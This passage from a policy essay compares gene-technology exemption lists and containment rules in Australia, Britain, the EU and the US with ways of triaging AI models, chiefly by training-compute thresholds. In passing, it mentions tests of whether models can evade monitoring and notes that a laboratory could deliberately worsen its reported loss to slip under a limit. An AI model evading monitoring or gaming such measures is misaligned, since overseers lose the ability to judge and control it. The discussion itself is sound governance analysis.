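Britain classifies laboratory work with modified microbes by risk. The UK Government's *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* require the person responsible for a project to assess its risks to people and the environment before it starts. The assessment puts the work into one of four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4.

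A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for genetic modification work. After that, class 1 projects need no separate notification, but class 2 projects do. A new site normally waits 45 days before starting class 2 work, while a site that has already notified class 2 work can start once it receives an acknowledgement. Class 3 and 4 projects need written consent, which takes up to 90 days at a new site and 45 at an established one. For class 2 and above, the laboratory must take advice from a genetic modification safety committee.

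The British system can handle an organism that no official anticipated, because the assessor evaluates the organism itself instead of looking it up in a list. The assessment has no fixed expiry date. A laboratory must review it immediately if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, and must tell the authorities about new information that could significantly affect the risks. But British laboratories have to assess each project from scratch, whereas Australian officials did much of that reasoning in advance when they wrote the schedules. The difference is one of degree, because Australian committees also judge whether a modification might make a microbe more harmful.

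The British method is similar to the self-assessment that Australia proposed for AI. It works better because, as with Australia's gene technology schedules, the assessor knows which organism is involved, what the new gene does and who will be in the room.

### Yusoff's case for copying the Act

Yusoff thinks Australia should base its AI law on the Gene Technology Act more than on the EU AI Act, and uses health care as the main example. The Gene Technology Act exists only to protect people and the environment. The EU law also promotes innovation and the uptake of AI, which Yusoff believes weakens its protective aim. Yusoff adds that the Gene Technology Act's process trigger covers research and development, while the EU law mostly doesn't apply until a product is ready for the market.

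Yusoff also objects to letting AI companies assess themselves. The companies know their products well, but they aren't independent and they profit from a low risk rating. A note-taking program for doctors might count as minimal risk in the EU, although it can invent details that end up in a patient's record. Yusoff argues that an independent regulator is involved in every stream under the Australian Act, with advice from scientists, an ethics committee and the public.

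Yusoff concedes that the regulatory model would probably slow innovation and would be hard to scale, since Australia has around 650 AI companies and foreign ones also sell there. The suggested answer is to work sector by sector, with safety committees inside hospitals and similar institutions. Yusoff cites a 2011 reform as evidence that a cautious law can loosen over time. It let many trials of modified human cells go ahead with only a committee's review, and experts credit it with attracting clinical trials to Australia.

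Parts of this description don't match the regulations. Yusoff writes that people must seek the Regulator's approval for all dealings, and that the Regulator has approved nearly 15,000 low-risk ones. Under regulation 13, a biosafety committee assesses an NLRD, and the Regulator learns about it afterwards. The OGTR's table lists 15,014 notifications since the scheme began, with "n/a" in the approvals column. Elsewhere in the article, Yusoff correctly says that committees evaluate low-risk work without individual assessment by the Regulator. The technical committee's role is also smaller than Yusoff suggests. The Regulator must consult the committee and the public on release licences, and may consult them on others. In 2024–25, consultation was therefore required for the 12 release licences but not for the 32 contained ones or the 751 notifications.

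Yusoff recommends the Act as a "high-touch" system, but the Regulator can look closely at 44 projects because it doesn't look closely at the other 751. This makes the Act more attractive to a regulator with too few staff than Yusoff suggests. It is a much weaker precedent for anyone who wants an independent official to check every AI product, because committees inside the organisations that want to do the work make most of the decisions.

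### Containment, and models that leave the laboratory

The bigger difficulty is that low-risk status in the Australian scheme depends on physical containment. Work with a modified mouse is an NLRD because the mouse lives in a certified building and trained people look after it. Companies, however, train AI models to release them, either by putting them online or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

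If Parliament copied the Act's structure, putting a chatbot on the market would count as an intentional release. The exempt and low-risk lists would cover only experiments inside the laboratory, so every commercial model, however weak, would need a release licence. These licences have the longest assessments, up to 255 working days or about a year, and the Regulator issued 12 of them in 2024–25. An AI regulator with 200 models in scope would face the same triage problem.

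A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers has some control, since it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up that control, much like handing out seeds. But even a hosted model sends its output to anyone who asks, and malicious code does its damage after it leaves the server. An exemption for a released model, whether hosted or published, therefore has to rest on what the model can't do, because its effects aren't contained in a laboratory.

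Yusoff has a point about containment before release, when it makes more sense. The EU AI Act's exemption for pre-release testing made it unclear how the law applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas the Gene Technology Act would already cover an Australian biologist in a similar position. Anyone conducting a notifiable low-risk dealing (NLRD) must work in a suitable facility and must not compromise the organism's containment. An equivalent for AI might require laboratories to run dangerous tests only on certified systems that are cut off from the internet. Yusoff's hospital committees also seem workable, because a hospital knows what it will use a program for, though its committee could hardly evaluate the underlying model.

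Some of the drafting would transfer to released AI models too. For microbes in the two highest risk groups, a modified version generally starts in the same group as its unmodified parent, and an AI regulator could likewise give a fine-tuned model the status of the model it came from. The exempt list can include well-understood DNA from a disease-causing organism, but not DNA that nobody has analysed. Under a similar rule, an AI model couldn't be exempt until its provider had tested it for certain dangerous abilities. A classification could also expire, although five years is far too long for a model whose users may discover new abilities within months.

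## Revising an exemption list: the dispute over gene-edited organisms

Officials write exemption lists around the techniques they know, and scientists later invent new techniques. Gene editing, which spread through laboratories in the 2010s, forced Australia, the European Union and the United States to decide whether exemptions for older ways of changing DNA should cover it. In Australia, a regulator and the ministers of nine governments made the decision, while in the EU and the United States, judges overruled officials or ruled before they did.

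To edit a gene, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut a cell's DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool for this is CRISPR-Cas9. The cell repairs the cut but often drops or adds a few letters of the genetic code, which can disable a gene. If the scientist adds nothing to guide the repair, biologists call the technique SDN-1, after "site-directed nuclease", the general name for the cutting enzymes. The scientist can instead choose the new sequence by adding a template, a piece of genetic material that the cell copies as it repairs the cut.

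A breeder might use SDN-1 to disable a gene that makes cut lettuce turn brown. Sunlight or a DNA copying error could cause the same mutation in a field, and a laboratory that sequenced the lettuce often couldn't tell whether the mutation came from editing.

### Australia rewrites an entry

Until October 2020, the first entry in Australia's list of organisms that don't count as GMOs covered any mutant whose mutation had not involved foreign DNA. According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Gene Technology Amendment (2019 Measures No. 1) Regulations 2019* (2019), officials had intended the entry for mutagenised organisms, such as plants that breeders had treated with radiation. But as technology and scientific vocabulary changed, the entry became ambiguous and people interpreted it differently. The edited lettuce contains no foreign DNA, so on a plain reading it was exempt.

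Exemption lists tend to leave too much regulated only if their entries are narrow. A general entry can exempt a technique that nobody had thought of when the entry was written, and officials may not notice until people start relying on the exemption.

The Gene Technology Regulator opened a review with a discussion paper in October 2016, which drew 740 submissions. A second consultation, on draft amendments, closed in February 2018 and drew 450. Ministers from the federal government and every state and territory had to approve the text. The federal government made the regulations in April 2019, and most of them took effect on 8 October 2019, almost three years after the discussion paper. This gave the states and territories six months to change their own laws, but the ACT Government (2020), which runs the territory around Canberra, issued its matching regulation only in September 2020.

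The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment (2019 Measures No. 1) Regulations 2019* (2019) settled the status of three kinds of organism:

- An organism is not a GMO if a scientist cut its DNA and added no template (SDN-1).
- It is a GMO if the scientist added a template of any kind.
- It is also a GMO if the scientist changed its DNA with a short, slightly mismatched piece of genetic material and no cutting enzyme.

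An SDN-1 organism is still a GMO if it has other traits from gene technology. Scientists often insert a gene for the cutting enzyme into the plant, and the plant counts as a GMO as long as it carries that gene. Offspring that inherit the edit but not the inserted gene don't count as GMOs.

These rules are clear, but they depend on how the scientist worked, not on the result. A lettuce missing one letter of its browning gene is a GMO if a template guided the repair, but not if the cell happened to lose that letter without one. An inspector who suspected a false claim would probably have to check laboratory records, because the plant itself might not show which method was used.

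The SDN-1 entry also doesn't limit which organism is edited or what the edit does. Some microbes become more harmful when they lose a gene, and a microbe edited to remove such a gene would fit the entry. The override in Part 3 of Schedule 3 wouldn't apply, since it covers only work that the Act covers. Other laws on dangerous microbes would still apply, but the Gene Technology Regulator would have no authority over it.

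Officials were more careful about organisms that already relied on the old entry. They knew of two, both bacterial strains, and listed each by name to preserve its status. They asked the public whether there were others, and nobody named any. Even so, they delayed the old entry's repeal until 18 months after registration to give anyone they had missed time to apply for permission. Anyone whose work moved into a stricter category in October 2019 had a year to get the right authorisation or stop.

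The same regulations tightened some rules, for example by requiring a licence for work with gene drives. They also added two more bacteria to the table of exempt hosts.

### The Senate vote, and a repeal that didn't happen

Either house of the Australian Parliament can cancel regulations by passing a disallowance motion. Greens senator Janet Rice moved one, and the Senate voted on 13 November 2019, five weeks after the SDN-1 entry had taken effect. The motion lost by 42 votes to 13, with support only from the Greens and the right-wing party One Nation, according to Countryman's *Gene bill survives ambush*.

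Rice argued that the change put A$48 billion of agricultural exports at risk (Campus Morning Mail, *Senate says no to Greens on genes*). Organic Industries of Australia, the organic farmers' body, feared for the country's reputation for "clean-and-green food" and wanted a proper risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis (*Its time to take a stand on gene technology*, 2019). Supporters included the medical research institutes, which said the old rules caused confusion about what was regulated, and dairy farmers, who wanted to use the new techniques.

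The organic farmers worried mainly about markets, which the Act doesn't cover, so the Regulator had no power to keep a harmless lettuce on the controlled list on the grounds that foreign buyers might object to it. Parliament could consider that objection, but it could only accept or reject the regulations, not add, for instance, a labelling rule that might have met some of the objection.

Yusoff writes that the call for disallowance failed at first, but that the item deregulating the technique was repealed a year later, after public campaigning. But the SDN-1 exclusion is still item 4 of Schedule 1 in the Australian Government's consolidated text of 26 February 2025. Item 1, the old entry on mutants, was repealed in October 2020, and the government had already scheduled that repeal in April 2019, seven months before the Senate vote.

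Yusoff may have confused the two items. The Australian Government's online register could also mislead a reader, because it shows the whole set of 2019 amending regulations as repealed on 9 October 2020. The government routinely repeals amending regulations once they have changed the main text, and the changes stay in force. Yusoff uses the supposed repeal as an example of community input reforming the scheme. There were two public consultations and a vote in Parliament, but the campaign against SDN-1 failed.

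### The wider reform, still unfinished

The SDN-1 change took less time than reforming the whole scheme. A review of the scheme began in 2017 and reported in October 2018, and governments are still putting its recommendations into law.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) describes a consultation in early 2026 that drew 50 submissions. Most supported the plan's main elements, including new risk tiers with a "GMO permit". Some wanted more clarity about a proposal to put certain gene-edited plants on the GMO Register. In June 2026 officials were still settling the policy and drafting the regulations. The bill to amend the Act still needed final drafting, endorsement by ministers and introduction to Parliament, according to the department's web page on the reform.

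In the meantime the government has made small changes to the list. In February 2025 it widened an entry on temporary treatments that don't alter an organism's genome, and it narrowed another, on DNA exchange within a single species, to cover only microbes. The first change applied at once. The second took effect a year later because it could make previously unregulated organisms count as GMOs.

CropLife Australia, the trade body for companies that sell pesticides and modified crops, argues in *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) that the delay from more than eight years of review and nine public consultations has itself held back investment. Its main complaint is about vague triggers. Under the proposals, whether a dealing is "novel" would affect who must be consulted and how long an assessment takes, but nobody has defined "novel". CropLife Australia reports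 that the Regulator intended the term to reduce the burden on dealings that officials had already examined thoroughly, but argues that this doesn't justify leaving it undefined.

CropLife Australia suggests borrowing a definition from the food standards code that Australia shares with New Zealand. Under the code, DNA that a person has inserted is "novel" in any of these cases:

- it comes from a species that has never been crossed with the recipient
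- somebody changed its sequence or arrangement before inserting it
- it comes from no existing species

A gene moved unchanged into lettuce from a wild relative that breeders have already crossed with it would therefore not be novel.

CropLife Australia also wants to shift the burden of proof. If an edited organism's genetic changes match what ordinary breeding or natural mutation could produce, it says, officials should have to identify a credible new hazard before imposing stricter rules. Its members would profit from this, but the argument is reasonable where a good comparison exists. Edited lettuce, for example, can be compared with the lettuce people have grown for thousands of years.

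### The European Union: a court dates the exemption

EU law had a similar entry. Directive 2001/18, the main law on releasing GMOs, defines them broadly and then exempts organisms produced by "mutagenesis", without saying which kinds of mutagenesis it means. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, refers to techniques that have conventionally been used in many applications and have a long safety record.

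A French small farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups challenged France's version of the exemption, and the French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. On 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the Court ruled that organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. The judges reasoned that the newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and could produce new varieties much faster and in much larger numbers. Gene-edited lettuce therefore needed the same authorisation as a crop with an inserted bacterial gene.

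Australia and the EU both had an old exemption that arguably covered gene editing. Australia's regulator rewrote its exemption to include SDN-1, while the Court interpreted the EU's to exclude it. The Court's cautious test exempts a technique only if it has a long safety record. Breeders will build up that record slowly, if at all, while each product needs a full authorisation. Radiation breeding stays exempt because breeders started using it decades ago, even though it can leave thousands of unplanned mutations in a plant.

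The directive lets the European Commission update several of its annexes to keep up with technical progress, but not the one that contains this exemption, so changing the exemption required new legislation. The Commission proposed a regulation on plants from "new genomic techniques" in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. Both institutions still had to formally adopt the deal, and a transition of about two years would follow.

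The regulation creates category 1 for plants that could also have come from nature or conventional breeding. Under the Commission's proposal, a plant qualifies if it differs from its parent by no more than 20 genetic changes, each of a permitted type. A change may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete or flip a stretch of any length. Breeders may also insert longer stretches that already exist in the species or its crossable relatives, as long as these don't interrupt one of the plant's own genes.

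The lettuce easily qualifies because it has only one small deletion. Unlike under the Australian rule, it would qualify whether or not the breeder used a template. The breeder has to submit evidence, and the authorities verify that the plant meets the criteria. The plant and its offspring are then exempt from most GMO rules, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers can't use the plants.

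Counting edits makes a plant's status easy to determine, but the count measures only how much the plant resembles an ordinary one. A small change can still matter a lot, since altering a single DNA letter in the right gene can make a crop tolerate a weedkiller. The French food safety agency, ANSES, questioned the scientific basis of the criteria in 2023. The EU's food safety agency replied in 2024 that treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones was justified.

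The negotiators partly accepted the objection. Under the deal, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however few edits they have. This exclusion works like the override in Part 3 of the Australian schedule, a protection that Australia's SDN-1 entry lacks.

### The United States: four and a half years, then nothing

The US Department of Agriculture regulates modified plants as possible plant pests, and in May 2020 it published a rule with a list of exemptions. A plant was exempt if it had a single change of one of these types:

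- the result of a cell repairing a cut without a template
- the replacement of one pair of DNA letters
- a gene or variant already known in the plant's gene pool

Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt. They could ask the department for a letter of confirmation but didn't need one. Of the three systems, only this one both listed its criteria by type of change and let developers decide.

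The rule also let the department add exemptions, without rewriting the rule, for changes that conventional breeders could achieve. Officials proposed five more exemptions in November 2023 and finalised them a year later, which is quick for this field.

On 2 December 2024, less than three weeks later, a federal judge in California vacated the entire 2020 rule in a case brought by farm and environmental groups. He ruled that the department had not adequately explained its change of policy. The ruling removed the original exemptions and the five new ones, along with parts of the rule unrelated to gene editing.

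The department went back to its earlier regulations, which apply mainly when a developer has used a plant pest, such as the bacterium that many laboratories use to carry genes into plants. It also revived its "Am I Regulated?" process, in which a developer describes a plant in a letter and officials reply. Many edited plants contain no plant-pest DNA, so they may well fall outside the old rules too, though for a different reason than under the 2020 rule. A company that had not asked for confirmation under the 2020 rule could rely only on its own reading of a rule that no longer existed.

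The judge objected to the department's reasoning and did not find that edited lettuce was dangerous, so a better explanation might have saved the same list. An agency that exempts something therefore needs to record why, in enough detail to persuade a court years later. This is a drawback of exemption lists, since opponents can challenge every entry.

### Writing an exemption for AI models

An AI exemption that names a technique would probably become outdated much as the Australian entry on mutants did. If officials had exempted "text-prediction models" in 2020, with phone autocomplete in mind, the exemption would have covered the model behind ChatGPT two years later. A measurable criterion avoids this problem if it tracks danger. For AI, the usual candidate is training compute, which is also difficult to keep up to date.

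Regulators could also compare a gene-edited plant with conventional plants, which people have grown and eaten for a very long time. The closest equivalent for a new AI model is a model that is already public, and entry 4E091 used the best open-weight model in roughly this way. But public models are only a few years old, so being no worse than them is much weaker evidence of safety than being no worse than a conventional plant.

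Speed also matters more for AI. If officials had opened an Australian-style review when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the new list would have taken effect in late 2025, after several generations of models. The American method, which lets officials add entries under standing criteria, took about a year and could presumably go faster. The academics who wanted Australia to list high-risk AI through instruments that ministers can update had the same idea. The legislature should state in the law that officials may change the list and what they must consider when they do, so that a court has less reason to doubt their authority.

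Removing an exemption is harder than adding one. Australia gave people a year to adjust, which works for a laboratory that can apply for a licence or destroy its samples. A company that hosts its own model could also restrict or withdraw it within a year. But if the exempt model has open weights, thousands of people may have copies by then, and the developer cannot recall them. Officials should therefore be stricter about exempting open-weight models and should ask for test results before the exemption starts, as the EU asks breeders for evidence before a plant enters category 1.

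## Training compute as the first filter

The EU sorts general-purpose models by training compute. All providers of these models have one set of duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have a second, heavier set. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers can apply this test without knowing anything about their customers, whereas Australia's proposed principles would require that knowledge.

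### Two sets of duties

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider has to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. It has to tell downstream companies enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to build on it safely. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

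Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including adversarially, and assess and reduce the large-scale risks the models might create. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models, and the machines that hold them, against theft and attack.

According to Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a copy of the EU AI Act's text checked against the official version, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as a proxy, so a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have these capabilities. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also add a model by decision.

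The threshold of 10^25 operations filters out many models. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough starting point for calling a model general-purpose. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23. At about the same time, Epoch AI had found 33 above 10^25. The comparison is rough because some of the 324 are not general-purpose models, but it suggests that the heavier duties apply to around one model in ten.

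### Counting the operations

Epoch works out the compute of some models from their size and the amount of data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. The total is:

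6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, a common design. If an eighth of the parameters are active at a time, the count falls to about an eighth of what the formula gives.

An outsider who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* assumed that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 2 × 10^15 operations a second, ran for three months at 40% of their top speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The chip speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, though, and the chips do only about half as many 16-bit operations, so guessing the wrong precision puts the estimate off by a factor of two. The American chip rules avoid this problem by multiplying operations by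 bits, but Article 51 counts only operations.

Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count also includes steps beyond the main training run that a developer takes to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It leaves out the computation used later to answer people's questions.

### Why legislators chose it

Developers reserve chips months before they need them, so they usually know whether a model will pass the 10^25 threshold before they finish training it. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing it or learning that it will. Almost no other fact about a model is available so early, and officials can't test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists.

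Small firms also rarely cross the 10^25-operation threshold by accident. Epoch estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this cost "a few $10M's". At that price, 10^25 operations cost something like $10 million in 2024, so the threshold is partly a test of spending.

The other reason is that models trained with more compute tended to be more capable. Where developers kept their compute figures secret, Epoch estimated them by fitting a curve between compute and benchmark scores. When it tested the method on several models with known figures, hiding each one in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate a tiny model from a huge one, but not to classify models near the threshold. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25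 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have placed the model in the wrong tier.

Wang and colleagues accept that compute is easy to define and measure, but call it a poor proxy for many of the harms that different applications cause. They want regulators to use such proxies sparingly and only after considering alternatives. Their objection is right for the biased screening tool, since a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one. It is weaker against the narrower use of compute to choose which models to test first for abilities like hacking, which so far have mostly appeared first in models that were expensive to train.

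### Twelve models or thirty-three

In April 2026, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, a news item on the site of the technology vendor Tech Jack Solutions, credited its count to Epoch. A few weeks later, the site's *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* put the number at more than 30. A third Tech Jack Solutions item, *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually*, described this as a rise from 12 to over 30 in under two weeks.

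The rise almost certainly didn't happen. Epoch's own list has 33 models, the newest from mid-2025, so the count had passed 30 about a year before the site reported the jump. The 33 models come from exactly 12 developers, so somebody may have mistaken the number of developers for the number of models, though nobody has confirmed this.

Epoch rates only nine of the list's 33 compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. It inferred several of the others from the models' performance, so those estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts performance. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they reached it.

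The list is fairly clearly over-inclusive. Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain were each trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They are weak models by the standards of late 2026. The list also includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo), whose risks have little in common with those of a model that writes code.

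None of this gives a count for December 2026. Epoch's list stops before GPT-5 and all of the Claude 5 models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi, a journalist for the regulatory news service MLex, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months of April 2026. If that was about right, the total is now probably well over 50.

### The forecasts

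In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They also predicted that each year would add more models than the year before. A month later, Epoch forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch counted only models it considered notable.

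It's too early to judge Kumar and Manning's ranges, since they run to 2028. The 10^25 range looks plausible, given that 33 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025 and more have since. The forecasts for 10^26 look less reliable. Epoch's median scenario assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing by 4.6 times a year, but developers have found other uses for their chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations.

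Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, without the steep growth expected under a fixed threshold. A small regulator could plausibly examine that many, since the hypothetical office of 36 people could evaluate 24 a year.

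The largest run on Epoch's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the moving line would be at 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure would stay above it. A moving line would keep the number of models manageable, but compute would still be a weak measure of capability. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, would stay above the line, while the newer and generally better GPT-4o would fall below it. Developers also keep the size of their runs secret, so a company couldn't work out its own status without the regulator's help, and a rival's training run could change that status overnight.

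### Strong models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published previously secret company figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI. A Chinese-language account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

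"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes training done after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models using more than 10^26, and guessed that they did. The American government restricted both families by letter in June. The disclosure therefore shows that some frontier models fall below the American threshold, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's strongest models do.

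"Far fewer than 10^26" is also not evidence that the European threshold of 10^25 misses models, since it could still mean several times 10^25. Anthropic seems to think a 10^25 threshold would catch its models, because it has been asking American lawmakers for one since June 2026. There is therefore strong evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses models it should catch, but at 10^25 this is only a worry about the future.

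The first cause is better methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, with 3.5 × 10^24 a year later. After three years it would need about 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to call a model general-purpose.

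The rate is uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it by training small models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest size tried, 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. The true rate at the frontier is probably higher, because the experiment left out private methods and everything after pretraining, and its largest models used only a millionth of the compute at the EU threshold. Even at the estimated rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 operations within about 14 months.

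The compute threshold misses any model that matches GPT-4 but used too little training compute to reach the threshold. This is a failure if every model as good as GPT-4 is dangerous. Missing these models does no harm if only the most advanced models matter, as the Act's definition implies. In that case, the problem is the old models that remain on the list.

### Learning from other models, and thinking for longer

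A developer can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which people in the field call distillation. Suppose a company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model with a trillion parameters, and then has it write a trillion tokens of worked answers. Writing needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter, so this takes 2 × 10^24. Training a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on those answers takes another 6 × 10^23. The smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, and on many tasks it may come close to the model that taught it. (The numbers are invented.)

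The EU count includes the compute the first model uses for writing but not the compute used to train it, whereas entry 4E091 would generally have included both. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have used a version of this method to make Claude Opus 4.8 from the base of Mythos 5.

The third cause is computation after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from which attempts succeed, can greatly improve it without changing its base model. Some models also work through a long chain of steps before they answer, and they do better when allowed to compute more. Regulators count reinforcement learning as training, but not the computation used to answer. For this reason, Epoch declined to use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

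Figures in 机器之心's account show how much this matters. The first column is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The second is Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
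| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a much better base model than o3 but scores lower.

These numbers come from a debate about whether loss could replace compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they could monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. But a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Kaplan also argued that a laboratory could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a good loss score, and that a cap on pretraining would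 push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research models are doing. Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in which measure becomes the limit, but the table supports the first objection regardless of motive. Capability scores have a drawback for triage because they are available only after the developer has built the model, and someone has to run the tests.

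### The laws that use 10^26

Lawmakers in California, New York and South Korea all chose a number ten times higher than the EU's.

| Law | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A similar revenue test, added by amendment | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours |
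| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose wide-reaching risks | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life, monitor incidents |

Under SB 53, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a report about the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to write the full framework. This answers part of Good Ancestors' complaint about the Australian plan, because a cost that is trivial for OpenAI can bankrupt a small firm. But the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute threshold, so a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties for a dangerous model that took 9 × 10^25 operations.

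Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said, the day Kaplan's post appeared, that the 10^26 line alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on it had left the Hugging Face intrusion out of scope. The models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish said Anthropic can't see other developers' figures, so he must have based this claim on other information. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called 10^26 a starting point. It now wants a 10^25 threshold for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently.

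The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. It still would not have covered cheaper distilled models, or those whose developers denied where the training data came from.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a different trigger. The rules would apply to companies, for instance those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development, and would cover everything those companies do. An accountant can check a company's spending, and that spending doesn't drop when somebody invents a better training method. The rules would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

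Kaplan's post gives this idea some unintended support. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A single run may no longer reveal much, but the total compute a company uses still separates the leading laboratories from everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both volunteered for company-based oversight by promising to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee who can test unreleased models.

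On Epoch's list, officials would have 33 models to examine under a model-based rule and 12 companies under a company-based rule. An office with 36 people could assign three to each company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models.

A spending threshold misses small firms, such as one that fine-tunes a published model until it is good at attacking computers. Once officials have picked the companies, they still have to decide which of each company's models to test first, because a large laboratory may have a dozen, most of them harmless.

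### Whether Europe should raise the line

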